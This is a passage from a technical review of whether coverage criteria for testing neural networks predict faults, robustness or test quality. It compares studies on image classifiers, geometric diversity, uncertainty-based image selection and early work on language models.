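Coverage rose along the sequence, but robustness did not rise steadily with it. The correlations between 12 coverage measures and 11 measures of the networks' robustness to attacks and the adversarial examples' quality were all between −0.4 and 0.4. Some criteria had little room to improve because the original training data already gave 100% neuron coverage at thresholds of 0.1 and 0.3, and several other measures started above 98%.

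Networks retrained on coverage-guided examples were more robust to the same kinds of alteration but remained vulnerable to PGD, while training against PGD improved robustness only to that attack and not to the coverage-guided alterations. If covering more classes exposed a network's faults in general, retraining on the coverage-guided examples should have helped against PGD as well.

Dong and colleagues suggest that retraining a network differs from fixing a bug because the retrained network may be very different from the one tested.

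### Counting faults instead of failures

A test set with 50 failures from one cause may be less useful than one with ten failures from ten causes. Aghababaeyan and colleagues therefore compared coverage with an estimate of the number of faults, using only natural images. They studied six combinations of network and dataset: two with handwritten digits, two with small photographs, one with clothes and one with house numbers. The networks classified 83% to 88% of the images correctly.

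They estimated the faults in four steps:

1. Collect the images that the network misclassifies, from both the training and the test data.
2. Describe each image by 512 features from VGG-16, a separate image classifier, together with its correct label and the label the network gave it.
3. Compress these descriptions to fewer dimensions and group images that lie close together, leaving out isolated ones.
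4. Count each group as one fault.

This gave between 85 and 187 faults per network. To check that the groups reflected shared causes, they took each of the ten largest groups, retrained two of the networks on 85% of its images and tested them on the rest. The retrained networks were right on 67% and 69% of the remaining images in the group, compared with 28% and 30% of the images in other groups. The failures in a group therefore seem to share a cause that retraining can correct, though the gain on other groups suggests that the causes overlap.

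For each network, Aghababaeyan and colleagues drew 60 random test sets at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images. A set detected a fault if it contained at least one image from that fault's group. They compared the number of faults each set detected with seven forms of coverage and with geometric diversity, which measures how varied the images are without running the network under test.

Geometric diversity treats each image's features as a vector and calculates the squared volume of the shape that the vectors span. Two images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) span a square with an area of 1, so their diversity is 1. If the second image instead has features (0.9, 0.1), the two vectors point in almost the same direction and span an area of 0.1, so the diversity is 0.01.

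With six combinations and five sizes, there were 30 correlations for each measure:

| Measure | Significant positive correlations with faults, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 30 |
| k-multisection coverage | 5 |
| Top-k neuron coverage | 4 |
| Surprise coverage, likelihood version | 3 |
| Neuron coverage | 2 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 2 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 2 |
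| Surprise coverage, distance version | 0 |

Because each correlation compares test sets of the same size, size can't explain the difference. The coverage criteria had 18 significant positive results out of 210, when chance alone would produce about five. With only 60 test sets, however, a correlation has to reach about 0.25 to be significant, so a weak relationship between coverage and faults could go undetected in most of these comparisons.

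The correlations for geometric diversity were consistent but modest, typically about 0.3, which accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the ranking of the test sets. The comparison may also favour diversity, because the same VGG-16 features define both the diversity score and the groups that count as faults. A set whose features are spread out might reach more groups of any kind.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues checked for this by grouping all the test images, including those the network got right. Test sets that reached more of these general groups did not detect more faults, which weakens the objection. In their preliminary experiments, however, the number of misclassified images did not correlate significantly with either coverage or diversity. The case for diversity therefore depends on accepting groups of misclassified images as faults.

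They also found that diversity and coverage were largely unrelated. Only 13 of 175 correlations between the two were positive and significant, so a more varied set of images did not reliably reach more of a criterion's targets.

### Adversarial examples and natural failures

Studies disagree partly because they consider different kinds of failure. Li and colleagues suspected that high-coverage tests succeeded because they searched for adversarial examples. Guo and colleagues report that Li's team found no significant correlation between neuron-based coverage and the error rate on natural images.

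*Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) separated the effect of failures from that of size by comparing test sets of equal size with different shares of adversarial examples. Guo and colleagues reported that surprise coverage rose with that share, while the criteria based on neuron outputs did not. When they instead varied the number of different labels in the test set, neuron coverage and k-multisection coverage rose with the number of labels, especially when there were few, while surprise coverage and neuron boundary coverage hardly changed.

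Surprise coverage measures how far an input's activity is from that of the training data, so it makes sense that it responds to adversarial examples. A natural failure need not be unusual in this way, and whether surprise coverage is a good indicator of natural failures remains an open question. It did poorly in Aghababaeyan and colleagues' experiment, but Guo and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhiyu Wang and colleagues in which it was a better indicator of natural errors than the neuron-based criteria.

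A study by Zenghui Zhou and colleagues (2025), also in the survey, used metamorphic testing, which doesn't need correct labels. The tester alters an input in a way that should leave the network's answer unchanged, or change it predictably, and counts how often the network breaks this rule. Some coverage criteria were correlated with the number of violations, but the result varied with the size of the test set, the rule and the data. A tester would therefore need to measure the correlation on a new network before relying on it.

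Wei Zheng and colleagues (2024) compared coverage with measures of whether a network treats individuals and groups fairly. Guo and colleagues report that Zheng's team found no strong positive correlation.

### The dispute over ranking test sets

Defenders of coverage can reply that these experiments mostly tested badly designed criteria. Yuan and colleagues take this view, and they devised NeuraL Coverage (NLC) to remove the flaws they saw in older criteria. To compare criteria with different scales, they built test sets whose order they thought was obvious and checked which criteria reproduced it. Kim and colleagues describe the sets, which appear here under plain names:

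| Test set | Contents |
|---|---|
| Original | 10,000 ordinary test images |
| Small noisy set | 100 test images, copied with random noise until there are 10,000 |
| Large noisy set | The same method, but with 100,000 images |
| Adversarial set | Images altered so that the network gets them wrong |
| Harmless set | 1,000 test images with adversarial-style changes that leave the network's answers the same |

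Yuan and colleagues assumed that more diverse test sets should score higher, so the original set should score above the large noisy set, and the large noisy set above the small one. They also assumed that sets better able to reveal faults should score higher, with the adversarial set first, the original second and the harmless set last. Many older criteria scored the adversarial set above the original, but only NLC also scored the original above the harmless set. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the older criteria respond to the unusual activity that adversarial changes cause, whether or not the network fails.

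That conclusion is plausible and fits Li and colleagues' suspicion, but Kim and colleagues reject the assumed order. They argue that coverage and the ability to reveal faults are different properties, so a set of only extreme cases could find many failures and still have low coverage. They also argue that the harmless changes may be useful because they move images closer to the border between two labels. If developers later retrain the network and the border shifts, these images may be the first to get a different answer.

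To test this, Kim and colleagues used DeepCrime, a tool that creates altered models by imitating common developer mistakes, such as choosing bad training settings. They made 101 altered models for the CIFAR-10 photographs and counted how many each test set exposed. The original set exposed 44, and the set with harmless adversarial changes, which should have been weaker, exposed 46.

A difference of two models out of 101 is too small to show that the harmless set is better, but it is evidence against treating the original set as clearly superior. The two experiments may also differ in how many images were altered. Yuan and colleagues altered only 1,000, while Kim and colleagues describe altering the original test set. If Kim and colleagues altered all 10,000 images, their result doesn't address the argument that the original set should score higher because it is ten times as large.

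Kim and colleagues also challenged the order based on diversity. They measured how much the distribution of neuron outputs on a noisy set differed from that on the original test images, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. The result depended on how they chose the 100 images to copy:

| How the 100 images were chosen | Divergence from the original test set |
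|---|---|
| At random | 0.0000587 |
| One from each of 100 clusters | 0.0000795 |
| All from a single cluster | 0.0114 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that a noisy set can keep most of the original's diversity. But their calculation averages the distributions over all the images in a set, and a random sample of 100 images should have nearly the same average as the 10,000 it came from, even if it lacks some kinds of image. This experiment is therefore weaker than the one with altered models. Yuan and colleagues' assumption that 10,000 different photographs are more varied than noisy copies of 100 still seems reasonable, even if a network's average activity doesn't show the difference.

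Dola and colleagues' experiment with simple shapes avoids part of this dispute, because they knew exactly which features each image contained. It is good evidence that their latent-feature criterion detects variety, at least in such images. It doesn't show that more varied tests find more faults, though Kim and colleagues describe the criterion as strongly correlated with fault detection.

Altered models are also an imperfect standard for judging test sets. According to Guo and colleagues, Dola and colleagues compared their own criterion with testing based on altered models and found that the usual alterations often fail to reflect the diversity of features in a test set. The number of altered models a set exposes may therefore be a poor measure of how varied the set is.

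Kim and colleagues recommend comparing criteria on many kinds of fault, ideally real ones from developers' work, but no comprehensive collection of such faults exists. They also suggest building a series of test sets in which each contains the one before, so that the order isn't in doubt. But each later set is also larger, so to show that a criterion recognises better tests and not just more of them, the researcher would also have to compare different additions of the same size.

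### Choosing which images to label

Coverage can also guide a search through existing images. A developer may have a million unlabelled photographs but money to label only a thousand, and wants to label those most likely to reveal errors. One approach is to repeatedly choose the image that adds the most coverage.

The main alternative to coverage is to choose the images on which the network is least certain. This needs only the network's output, such as 51% for "cat" and 49% for "dog". Guo and colleagues describe two studies that favour it. In 2021, Wei Ma and colleagues found that measures of uncertainty correlated moderately to strongly with misclassification, and that retraining networks on images chosen by uncertainty improved accuracy more than retraining on images chosen by coverage. In 2022, Weiss and Tonella found that DeepGini, an uncertainty measure, outperformed coverage overall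 in ordering tests, choosing images for retraining and running time.

By contrast, Zhiyu Wang and colleagues found that the distance version of surprise coverage put errors earlier in the order than both the neuron-based criteria and the uncertainty measures. Uncertainty measures also give low priority to images that the network gets wrong with high confidence.

A test set chosen to contain many errors is also a poor basis for estimating accuracy. Methods that shrink a test set to estimate accuracy try to keep it representative. However, Guo and colleagues report that Chunyu Zhao and colleagues (2022) found that earlier methods left out some labels entirely, which made the estimates worse.

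### Language models

In 2025, Guo and colleagues described coverage for GPT-type language models as largely unexplored. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren and colleagues, 2026) is one of the first substantial tests. Ren and colleagues found that, overall, the criteria are adequate for judging variety but weak at revealing errors, which resembles the results for neuron-based criteria on images.

In their experiment, plain NLC fell when they added adversarial texts to the test set, which shows how misleading a measure can be. A tester using it to choose between the two sets would have preferred the smaller one, although the larger one contained all the same texts plus the adversarial ones.

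The experiment used classification, where each text has a correct label. A model that writes a summary or answers a question can produce many acceptable texts, so researchers must decide what counts as a failure. Guo and colleagues list some measures for models that generate text, such as the share of wrong words in a transcript or the overlap between a generated summary of computer code and one written by a person. The number of failures then depends on the threshold the researcher sets, so the correlation between coverage and failures may depend on it too.
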